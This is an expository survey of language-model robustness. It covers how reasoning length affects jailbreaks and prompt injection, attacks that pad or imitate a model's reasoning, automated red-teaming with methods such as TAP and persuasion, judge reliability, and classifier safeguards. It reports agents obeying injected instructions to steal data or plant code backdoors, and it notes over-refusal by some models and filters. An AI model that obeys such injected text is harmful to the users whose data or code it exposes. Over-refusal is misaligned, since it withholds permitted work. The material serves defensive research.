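If reasoning protects a model, an attacker can try to make it reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason much less, which made a many-shot attack more successful. The prompt had less effect on o1-preview, though they warn that another prompt might work better. A defender can watch for this attack, because unusually short reasoning is easy to detect.

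Attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than on typical cases, at every requested reasoning level except the lowest. In these long cases, the models seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops. Hard cases may lead to both long reasoning and errors, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra length caused the failures. But it shows that a defender can't judge a single answer's safety by how much reasoning preceded it. An attacker might also cause such loops on purpose, a tactic that Zaremba and colleagues call "nerd sniping".

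### When the attacker can read the reasoning

OpenAI doesn't show users the full reasoning of its o1 models, but anyone who runs an open model can read all of its reasoning. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set a limit of between 100 and 16,000 tokens for each model's reasoning. If a model reached its limit, they made it answer, and if it stopped early, they added "Wait" to keep it reasoning.

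The open models behaved much like OpenAI's when judged by final answers alone. As the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and the share of attempts to extract a secret from its prompt that it resisted rose from about 60% to 80%. In both tests, the prompt included an explicit rule for the model to apply. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed with the budget. Anthropic found in August 2025 that extended thinking, its name for longer reasoning, only slightly raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate of harmless replies to plain harmful requests, from 98.45% to 99.06%.

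Wu and colleagues then counted a failure whenever the forbidden material appeared anywhere in the reasoning, even if the final answer was safe. By this measure, longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful. For a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20%.

They explain the reversal with a short calculation. If each token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something forbidden, whatever came before it, then the probability that $L$ tokens reveal something is at least

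$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With $p=0.0001$, this is 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. Real models don't have a constant risk per token, but the direction of the trend doesn't depend on that assumption, because writing more can't remove a secret that has already appeared in the reasoning. The measure could therefore only get worse as a given chain of reasoning grew, and the experiment shows by how much.

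How serious this is depends on what the attacker wants. A secret key leaks as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, and dangerous instructions are as useful to an attacker there as in the answer. With prompt injection, however, the attacker usually needs the model to act, and the model may have to mention an injected instruction in its reasoning to reject it. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, this makes the steep fall for prompt injection the least worrying of the three in practice.

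Hiding the reasoning removes only some of these risks. Some models can use tools while reasoning, so a bad decision can have consequences before there is a final answer to check. Wu and colleagues simulated this with open models and found that Phi-4-reasoning's robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Because the tools weren't real, this is only preliminary evidence about deployed agents. Hidden reasoning can also leak. In a public competition, people got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

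### When the attacker shapes the reasoning

An attacker who can influence a model's reasoning doesn't need to read it. Fortune (2025) reported in November on a study in which attackers filled a model's reasoning with harmless material so that it gave little attention to the harmful request. The attack succeeded 27% of the time with minimal reasoning, 51% at natural lengths and at least 80% with extended reasoning. More inference compute didn't protect the model because the attackers controlled how the model used it.

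Attackers can also write text that looks like the model's own reasoning, so that the model appears to have already considered and approved a request. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes a public competition to attack AI agents, lists this among the common strategies.

Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026), in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, tested the strategy on agents built with recent open models. They wrote prompt injections in the style of each model's reasoning, with goals such as stealing data or planting a backdoor in code. These injections succeeded up to 50% of the time but never when the same goals were worded as ordinary instructions from a user, so their success depended on imitating the reasoning. Removing the tags that mark reasoning did not reliably stop the attacks.

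Some newer models carry out their intermediate reasoning steps in a few vectors of numbers instead of in text. This gives an attacker no written reasoning to read or imitate, but in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found these models generally less robust than models that write their reasoning out, especially against attackers who can see a model's internals. The vectors also compress the reasoning, so it isn't clear whether the models are less robust because they don't write out the steps or because they do less computation.

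### Reasoning about a picture the model has misread

Pictures altered to fool other models also fooled a version of o1 that accepts images. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time, and the longest reasoning reduced this only to 39%. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* investigates why. Brian Bartoldson led both this project and the work on scaling laws for CIFAR-10.

Bartoldson's team proposed the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra inference compute helps more when the components of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. The model can then still interpret the input well enough to apply its instructions. Otherwise its reasoning starts from a mistake, as KataGo's search does when the network misjudges a ring of stones. In one example, a vision-language model described an altered picture of a water bird as a person swimming. Claude then misidentified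 the subject from that description with both short and long reasoning.

Adversarial training makes attacked pictures more familiar to a model, so RICH predicts that longer reasoning will help adversarially trained models most. A test of this prediction compared three related vision-language models on a standard set of questions. Under attack, the model with no adversarial training answered 0% correctly, the one with light adversarial training of its image encoder answered 23%, and the one trained against attacks throughout answered 61%.

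The first comparison used more inference compute but no reasoning. The attacker altered a picture until the model gave a wrong colour, shape or texture for an object, and could change each colour value by up to 16 or 64 on a scale of 0 to 255. The defender added a correct description of the object to the prompt up to five times, with an instruction to trust the description over the picture. The table gives the average number of attack steps needed to fool each model with no description and with five copies.

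| Adversarial training | Changes up to 16 | Changes up to 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 → 7.0 | 6.2 → 7.4 |
| Light | 18.8 → 27.2 | 6.7 → 9.2 |
| Throughout | No success in 100 steps | 25.4 → 63.2 |

The pattern fits RICH. The lightly trained model benefited more when the changes were small, and only the most robust model gained much against large ones. But this is weak evidence about reasoning, because the added text contained the right answer. For the most robust model, the first copy raised the number of steps from 25.4 to 50.8, and the next four raised it only to 63.2. The standard errors are eight to ten steps, so the benefit of repetition is uncertain.

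In the second comparison, which did use reasoning, the models classified 200 altered pictures either immediately or after describing what they saw. Describing the picture first raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% for the model without adversarial training, from 56.0% to 65.5% for the model with light adversarial training, and from 62.0% to 73.0% for the model trained adversarially throughout. The gains were larger with more adversarial training, as predicted, but 200 pictures are too few to be sure that the difference between 6.5 and 11 points is real.

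Before reasoning, the most robust model was exactly as accurate on the altered pictures as on the originals, and reasoning raised its accuracy on both by about the same amount. Adversarial training had apparently removed the effect of this attack, so reasoning could help as it normally does. Greater size did not have the same effect. On the altered pictures in a harder version of the test with 1,000 possible labels, reasoning raised the accuracy of a model with 90 billion parameters only from 27.0% to 27.5%.

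The team also adversarially trained the image encoder of InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model. Thousands of tokens of reasoning gave the model little extra robustness before this training but helped significantly afterwards. In one case, both versions received an altered picture of a weevil, a beetle with a distinctive snout. The trained version mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning, while the original mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and gave the wrong answer.

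Training on attacked pictures and longer reasoning can also partly replace each other. Some versions of InternVL trained with more weight on attacked pictures gained less from longer reasoning, possibly because training had already provided most of the available improvement.

### Reasoning agents in 2026

Agents less often work under the conditions that helped o1. They read long documents from many sources, and a malicious instruction may look like part of the task. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested prompt injections in simulated banking, messaging, office and travel tasks. They saved the state of each task when the agent first read the injection, then reran it from there several times with reasoning on or off.

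Reasoning lowered the attack success rate from 42% to 32% for Qwen3-8B. But it raised the rate from 62% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 6% to 51% for a small Nemotron model. The attacks weren't adapted to each model, and adaptive attacks might produce different figures.

The repeated runs help explain why reasoning can make a model either more or less robust. In 7% of situations without reasoning, and 28% with it, Qwen3-8B obeyed the attacker in some runs but not in others. When Jia and colleagues stopped the model partway through its reasoning and had it continue several times from the same point, the outcome varied less the later they stopped it. Reasoning therefore influences the decision, but it can lead the model either towards the injected instruction or away from it. Most of the runs that obeyed the injection had discussed it early on, so noticing it wasn't enough to resist it.

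Anthropic published a similar comparison in July 2026, using attackers that had refined their injections against Claude models. The table gives the success rate per attempt, first without extended thinking and then with it, with no outside safeguards in place.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.44% → 7.03% | 6.21% → 7.14% | 17.8% → 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.29% → 0.31% | 6.04% → 2.25% | 1.01% → 0.93% |
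| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41% → 0.56% | 0.39% → 0.54% | 4.30% → 3.70% |

Extended thinking lowered the rate in four of the nine comparisons and raised it in five, though most of the differences were tiny. For Opus 4.8, it more than halved the rate in coding and nearly doubled it in browser use. The coding and computer-use tests covered only 40 and 14 scenarios, so a few unusual ones could have a large effect. Still, a developer can't assume that a setting that makes an agent safer at one job will make it safer at another.

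Reasoning brought little benefit in the 2025 competition either. It slightly improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's robustness and made a negligible difference for o3-mini. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* concludes that extra reasoning doesn't necessarily help unless it is directed at the vulnerability.

### When reasoning can replace other defences

Zaremba and colleagues list four things a model needs to respond safely under attack. It must separate the parts of its input, such as instructions and data. A clear rule must exist, the model must know it, and the model must be able to apply it to unusual cases. They claim that longer reasoning helps only with the last.

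On the arithmetic tasks, the prompt supplied the other three conditions, and reasoning worked without adversarial training. A developer can create similar conditions for some narrow jobs by marking untrusted text clearly and stating exactly what the model must not do with it. The developer must also hide the reasoning if it could reveal a secret, and should keep the model from using tools until it has finished checking.

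Adversarial training has to come first for altered pictures, because a rule helps little if the model can't recognise what a picture shows. The same is probably true of text that imitates the model's own reasoning. The model has to learn which text is its own before it can reject the rest, and it hasn't reliably learned this from longer reasoning. A vague policy needs rewriting however the model is trained.

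Even where longer reasoning makes a model more robust, it can take a lot of compute. QwQ-32B's failure rate against prompt injection fell from about 65% to 25%, a factor of 2.6, when its reasoning budget grew 160-fold. A developer can limit the compute used by reserving the longest reasoning for actions that would do serious harm.

Attackers can also overcome much of the protection from longer reasoning by trying repeatedly. In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of coding agents, extended thinking cut the success rate of a single attempt against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 31.6% to 18.3%. When the attacker had 200 attempts at each goal, extended thinking cut the share of goals reached from 87.5% to 70.0%. In computer use, the attacker reached 92.9% of goals with or without extended thinking. A defender who relies on reasoning therefore also needs a way to detect and stop repeated attempts.

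## Successive frontier models against improving attackers

A new frontier model usually differs from its predecessor in size, safety training and length of reasoning. Tests of released models therefore can't separate the effects of these changes, but they can show whether models are becoming harder to break in practice. The results depend heavily on the attacker, because many attackers now use language models, which are also improving.

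### When one language model attacks another

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The 22 attackers were open models. Safety-trained models tend to refuse to write jailbreaks, so Panfilov and colleagues first removed the attackers' safety training by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples. The 29 targets kept their safety training and included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

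The attackers used four methods that imitate human attackers: PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo. TAP turns PAIR's repeated rewriting into a branching tree of prompts and drops the weakest branches. PAP rewords the request once, using a persuasion technique, and Crescendo works up to the request over a conversation. Panfilov and colleagues tested each attacker-target pair on 50 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked. They kept the best method's result for each pair.

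The researchers measured each model's ability by its share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its exam score. Scores on social-science questions predicted success better than scores on science and mathematics, perhaps because jailbreaking and persuasion draw on the same understanding of people. Targets with higher scores were harder to break, and attack success fell quickly once a target scored above the best attacker's exam score of about 62%.

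The evidence about attackers is stronger than the evidence about targets. Panfilov and colleagues could change the attacker while keeping the target the same, but the targets differed in safety training as well as ability. That training can matter a lot. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted, even against much stronger attackers. The Llama 2 models were known for refusing too readily, and the smaller Llama 3 model had apparently received adversarial training. Later Llama models were no more robust than other models of similar ability.

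### Why a fixed attacker falls behind

Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve for each target and took the median across targets, leaving out the four early Llama models:

$$\log\frac{R}{1-R}=1.73\,\delta-0.79,\qquad \delta=\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here $R$ is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds, and $a$ and $t$ are the exam scores of the attacker and the target. The capability gap, $\delta$, is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the target's is higher. If the target's odds of answering an exam question correctly double while the attacker's stay the same, the odds of a successful attack fall by a factor of about 3.3.

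Panfilov and colleagues forecast how well people will do against future models by treating a human attacker as a model whose score stays at 89.8%. The table uses the same curve to compare that attacker with one whose model always matches the target.

| Target's exam score | Success of a fixed human attacker | Success of an equally capable attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 31% |
| 89.8% | 31% | 31% |
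| 95% | 11% | 31% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 31% |

The last column never changes because the formula depends only on the gap. Models could therefore become nearly impossible for an unaided person to jailbreak while an attacker with an equally good model succeeds as often as before. A model already in use becomes more vulnerable as stronger attackers appear, because its ability stays fixed. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers retest existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

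Both forecasts go well beyond the data. Every frontier target outscored every attacker, so the experiment didn't test a frontier model against an equally capable attacker. The forecast for human attackers is even less certain, because an exam score doesn't capture how people attack. They share tricks, reuse them on new requests and can use a language model as an assistant. The attack method also matters, since TAP still worked at larger capability gaps than the other methods.

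### Three Claude models on the same requests

If ability and safety training both improve with each release, each new model should be harder for similar attackers to break. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested this on three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1) with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Open models without safety training attacked all three using TAP's tree search and PAP's one-shot persuasion. Five language models from different companies judged each apparent success, and Franco counted those that at least four rated harmful.

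| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search, answered prompts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered prompts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

On the shared attacks, Fable 5 was about twice as robust as Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 was less robust than both. Three models are too few to establish a long-term trend, but these results suggest that robustness is not improving steadily.

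Measured vulnerability depends considerably on the choice of attack. Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 were almost equally vulnerable to tree search, and most of the overall difference between them came from persuasion. Franco also tested the two older models on fixed tricks, such as encoding a request or wrapping it in a role-play template. In nearly 47,000 attempts on each model, these worked 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5.

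The last two rows of the table leave out prompts that got an empty reply. Fable 5 answered only 56.1% of the attacking prompts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among answered prompts, tree search worked about equally well on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so Fable 5's advantage came mostly from answering less often. An empty reply still protects against misuse, however. Some of the empty replies may have come from separate filters that Anthropic runs on both Fable models. Anthropic adjusted these filters in Fable 5.1 to block fewer legitimate requests.

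The models were also weak on different subjects. Attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1 on requests about psychological manipulation. Opus 4.8 failed on 21.9% of attempts to get help with software exploits, while neither Fable model failed on any. The failure rate on child-safety requests under tree search fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 did worse overall.

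One flaw in the comparison is that Franco changed the attacker between rounds. The older models faced a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Fable 5.1 faced a newer Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion. If the newer attacker was more capable, Panfilov's results suggest it would have succeeded more often against any target. Franco replies that a better attacker should have helped both methods about equally, but persuasion worked 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, while tree search worked less than twice as often. That argument isn't conclusive, because persuasion gives the attacker one chance to write a convincing prompt and may depend more on the attacker's skill. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

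Anthropic's own tests make a real decline more plausible. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model gave harmless replies to 94.67% of plainly harmful requests, down from 96.94% for Fable 5. Expert reviewers also found Fable 5.1 somewhat easier to persuade when a harmful request was framed as legitimate, for example as an academic exercise. With the standard instructions of Anthropic's consumer app, the two models gave harmless replies at almost the same rate, 99.53% and 99.54%.

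Franco also counted requests that a model would have answered without any attack, so Fable 5.1's higher rate may partly reflect its greater willingness to answer plain requests.

### How much depends on the judge

The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on how many of the five judges must call an apparent success harmful. If one vote is enough, Opus 4.8 is slightly more vulnerable, at 10.39% compared with 9.91%. If all five must agree, Fable 5.1 is more vulnerable, at 4.11% compared with 1.37%. Fable 5 is the most robust under every rule. The judges differed greatly in strictness. GPT-6 Astra Pro called 66.5% of the apparent successes harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash called only 20.0% harmful.

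An earlier version of the study, *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), used a majority vote of three judges. It reported an 11.5% success rate for tree search against Opus 4.8, compared with 8.5% in the later version. One judge approved nearly everything, so an attack usually needed only one of the other two votes to count as a success.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with people. The researchers attacked four open models and collected 6,642 replies that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The researchers then tested four other automatic judges on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and on average the judges did little better than guessing.

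Those replies were harder to judge than a typical sample, because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals. But attack success rates depend on these doubtful cases, especially when the attacker makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 25 attempts is about 22%.

In one comparison, sending many randomly altered copies of a request appeared to be the most successful attack, but it was the least successful after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

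The HarmBench classifier, which Panfilov and colleagues used to score their attacks, was one of the judges that did badly in the audit. Their 31% success rate when attacker and target are equally capable may therefore be too high. The overall trend is more reliable because the same judge scored every pair, but it could still be distorted. The audit found replies from smaller models slightly harder to judge, so the error may vary with the target's ability.

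Adding more judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. On some requests, the judges in the audit agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Franco's judges are much newer and more capable, so they may be far more accurate, but nobody has checked a large sample of their verdicts by hand. Franco read a few of the unanimous verdicts and found that about a fifth of the replies began like refusals and then supplied the harmful content. A person who read only the opening lines would have marked these replies as safe.

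### How long an expert needs

The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak measures the attacker's effort more directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as long to find in one model as in another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

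This fits the forecast that human attackers will fall behind, but the models' greater ability may not be the main reason. AISI tests a model together with its developer's other safeguards, which were also improving. The gains were limited to certain models and kinds of request, and the government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, notes that protection still varied between companies.

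AISI also found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Several hours of expert work would deter a casual user, but not necessarily an attacker who can reuse the jailbreak until the developer blocks it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, on the company's own tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, the refusal rate rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The failure rate therefore fell by a factor of almost five. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* credits new training techniques aimed at robustness, so these results are poor evidence that general capability alone caused the improvement.

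### Public competitions

In competitions, many people with different ideas attack the same models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a spring 2025 contest in which Claude models were the most robust of the 22 tested. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* covers a later contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 prompt-injection attempts on agents based on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply showed no sign of it.

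The attacks succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and correlated only weakly (−0.31) with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. With 13 models, that result is compatible with anything from a strong negative correlation (about −0.74) to a weak positive one (0.29). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks worked nearly twice as often on Gemini. Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often on more capable models, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5.

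Panfilov and colleagues found a much stronger link between ability and robustness than the competition did. Their targets ranged from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to frontier models, while the competition's models were closer in ability. Differences in safety training are likely to matter more among models of similar ability. The two studies also used different types of attack, and jailbreaks and prompt injections exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions in different ways.

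The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model in the competition and two outside it. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that improvement is probably real, but the comparison favours the newer model because competitors had tailored attacks to Gemini 2.5 Pro but not to Gemini 3 Pro.

Attacks that worked on robust models transferred best to other models. Those that beat Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none that beat the Qwen model worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can break the most robust model may therefore be able to break most of the others with little extra effort.

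For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so competitors showed no sign of running out of attacks. They succeeded less often against Opus 4.5, but still broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

### Low scores and stronger attackers

Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, uses attacks from its contests to test new models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far. By September, Fable 5.1 had a better one. When an attacker had 15 attempts, at least one succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 4.8% for Opus 5 and 6.5% for Fable 5. The best model from another company had a rate of 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was more robust than Fable 5 on this test, the reverse of Franco's result for jailbreaks.

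The attacks in that test are fixed, however. For coding agents, Anthropic also used Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to write prompt injections for 40 test scenarios. In September, Anthropic published results for an earlier version of Shade and a stronger one trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives success rates per attempt, with extended thinking on and without Anthropic's separate injection detectors.

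| Target | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as either Fable model against the earlier attacker, but it was the most vulnerable of the four models against the stronger one. Sonnet 5 was the most robust against both attackers, though its failure rate rose about 65-fold against the stronger one. With 200 attempts per scenario, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 or more of the 40 scenarios against every model. Anthropic considers this a stress test that gives attackers unrealistic advantages, since a real attacker rarely knows the exact target or gets 200 attempts unnoticed.

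Fable 5.1's figures mostly reflect the behavior of an older model, Opus 4.8. When one of Anthropic's filters detects a risky cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5.1. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger test. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Even if those 2,826 requests had been independent and typical, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of about one in a thousand. They weren't typical, because the filter had chosen which ones Fable 5.1 saw. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes, each read by an agent. At a rate of one in a thousand, the attacker could expect to compromise one of them.

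Attack success depends on the setting as well as the attacker. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that prompt injections against Opus 4.6 never worked in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 also resisted injections in chat much better than those that arrived through tools and outside content.

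Robustness in computer use has clearly improved. In September, Anthropic reported that Shade's attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in only two of 14 computer-use scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The improvement since the February test is large, though that test may have used a different attacker.

Anthropic also corrected part of its July 2026 comparison of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with and without extended thinking, because the coding and computer-use runs labelled "without thinking" had allowed it. In the corrected computer-use tests, extended thinking cut the attack success rate from 3.57% to 0.18% for Opus 5 and from 4.86% to 2.25% for Sonnet 5. The July figures had greatly understated this benefit for Opus 5. In coding, against the stronger attacker, extended thinking halved Sonnet 5's rate but raised Opus 5's from 84.94% to 90.93%.

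### What a jailbroken model can still do

A success rate measures how often an attack works, but the harm also depends on how useful the answers are. Many jailbreaks make a model less capable, for example by forcing it to decode a cipher while it works on the problem. If this loss of capability stayed the same as models improved, it would provide some protection.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much capability five Claude models lost under 28 jailbreaks. They used harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones, tried ten ways of prompting for an answer and kept the best score for each jailbreak. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6 with the longest reasoning lost 7.7%. Better models were better at decoding the ciphers used in jailbreaks, which explains part of the difference.

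On all five tests, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 with the longest reasoning outscored Sonnet 4.5 working normally. An attacker who jailbreaks the newer model can therefore get better help than the older one could have given without restrictions. Halving the success rate of jailbreaks may not halve the expected harm, because each remaining success may help the attacker more.

The most effective attack in the study adds an automatically discovered string to the front of a request to get it past Anthropic's filters. It reduced Opus 4.6's score by only about 2%, and versions of the string that evaded the filters better did not reduce the score any further. Most of the other jailbreaks don't get past current filters, so the average loss across all the jailbreaks doesn't predict the loss attackers will face.

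Jailbreaks still reduce performance on harder work. Across the five models, the average loss was 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied most on recall. In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues, in which the model acted as an agent on a biology task, a few of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40% in a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. An attacker who needs a model for a long task may therefore still lose much of its ability.

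## Safeguards outside the model

Jailbroken frontier models keep most of their abilities, so developers also use safeguards that can still work when the model fails. They can run a separate classifier that checks requests and answers and blocks the harmful ones. They can also limit the actions an agent can take, so an attacker who fools the model can't do much with it.

### How a classifier guards a model

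Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers, because it builds them from a written set of rules, or constitution. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the process:

1. Write the rules. They list restricted content, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals, and permitted content close to it, such as high-school chemistry. Without the permitted list, the classifier would block too many harmless questions.
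2. Generate examples. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for the categories on both lists.
3. Vary the examples. Language models and other software translate them, reword them and wrap them in known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
4. Train two classifiers on the results, along with ordinary harmless text. Both are language models themselves. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as the main model writes it, estimating after each token whether the whole answer will turn out to be harmful.
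5. Screen the traffic. If either classifier's score passes a threshold, the system refuses the request or cuts off the answer.

To block a new subject, the developer changes the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers. The main model stays as it is.

### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by prototype classifiers, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000, and were told how the system worked. In an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), they submitted 113 reports. No report had answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give, and none had more than five answers with full detail.

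However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's app. A filter that strict will stop many attacks because it refuses such a large share of all requests.

A later version used smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted content. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 5,681 attempts to get information about chemical weapons, using kinds of jailbreak they had left out of the training data. It blocked more than 95% of them, while the model's own safety training blocked 14%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to answer queries. This version is much more practical, but the evidence for its robustness is weaker because the attacks were fixed in advance and no one in the study tried to break it.

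The two types of classifier also add to each other. On a sample of prompts from the competition, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% on one with it. The request classifier cut this to 2%, and both classifiers together cut it to 0.5%. (The starting rate is low probably because participants had changed the meaning of many questions to get them past the filters.)

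Sharma and colleagues argue that even an imperfect filter can prevent a complicated crime. Their best participant got full answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a full answer at each step of a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. It also leaves out attackers who retry a failed step or find the missing answer elsewhere.

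### A successor that needs much less compute

The 2025 answer classifier read only the answer, which can look harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate question and answer classifiers with one that reads both together. This took 50% more compute, so they looked for a way to run the new classifier less often.

The final system uses a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of signals that the main model already produces as it writes. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs an estimated 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe checks all traffic and passes the most suspicious 5.5% to a full classifier, and the system then combines both scores. The combination caught more attacks than either part alone because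 the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

People attacked four versions of the system. Each serious failure in the table is a single attack that drew reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Added compute (2025 design = 100%) | Attempts | Serious failures | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
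| Question and answer together | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses less compute than the 2025 design in this comparison. It adds less than 1% if the 2025 design added about as much compute as the one that Sharma and colleagues measured.

The gain in robustness is less certain. At the 2025 design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests.

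Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own copy of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the drop therefore came from something other than the new design.

In about 1,736 hours, no participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system. With substantial effort, experts outside the reward programme found some for the version with two classifiers in sequence.

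### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

A filter can send flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that check every request and pass flagged ones to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, while telling the user about the switch. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release of a model of this class.

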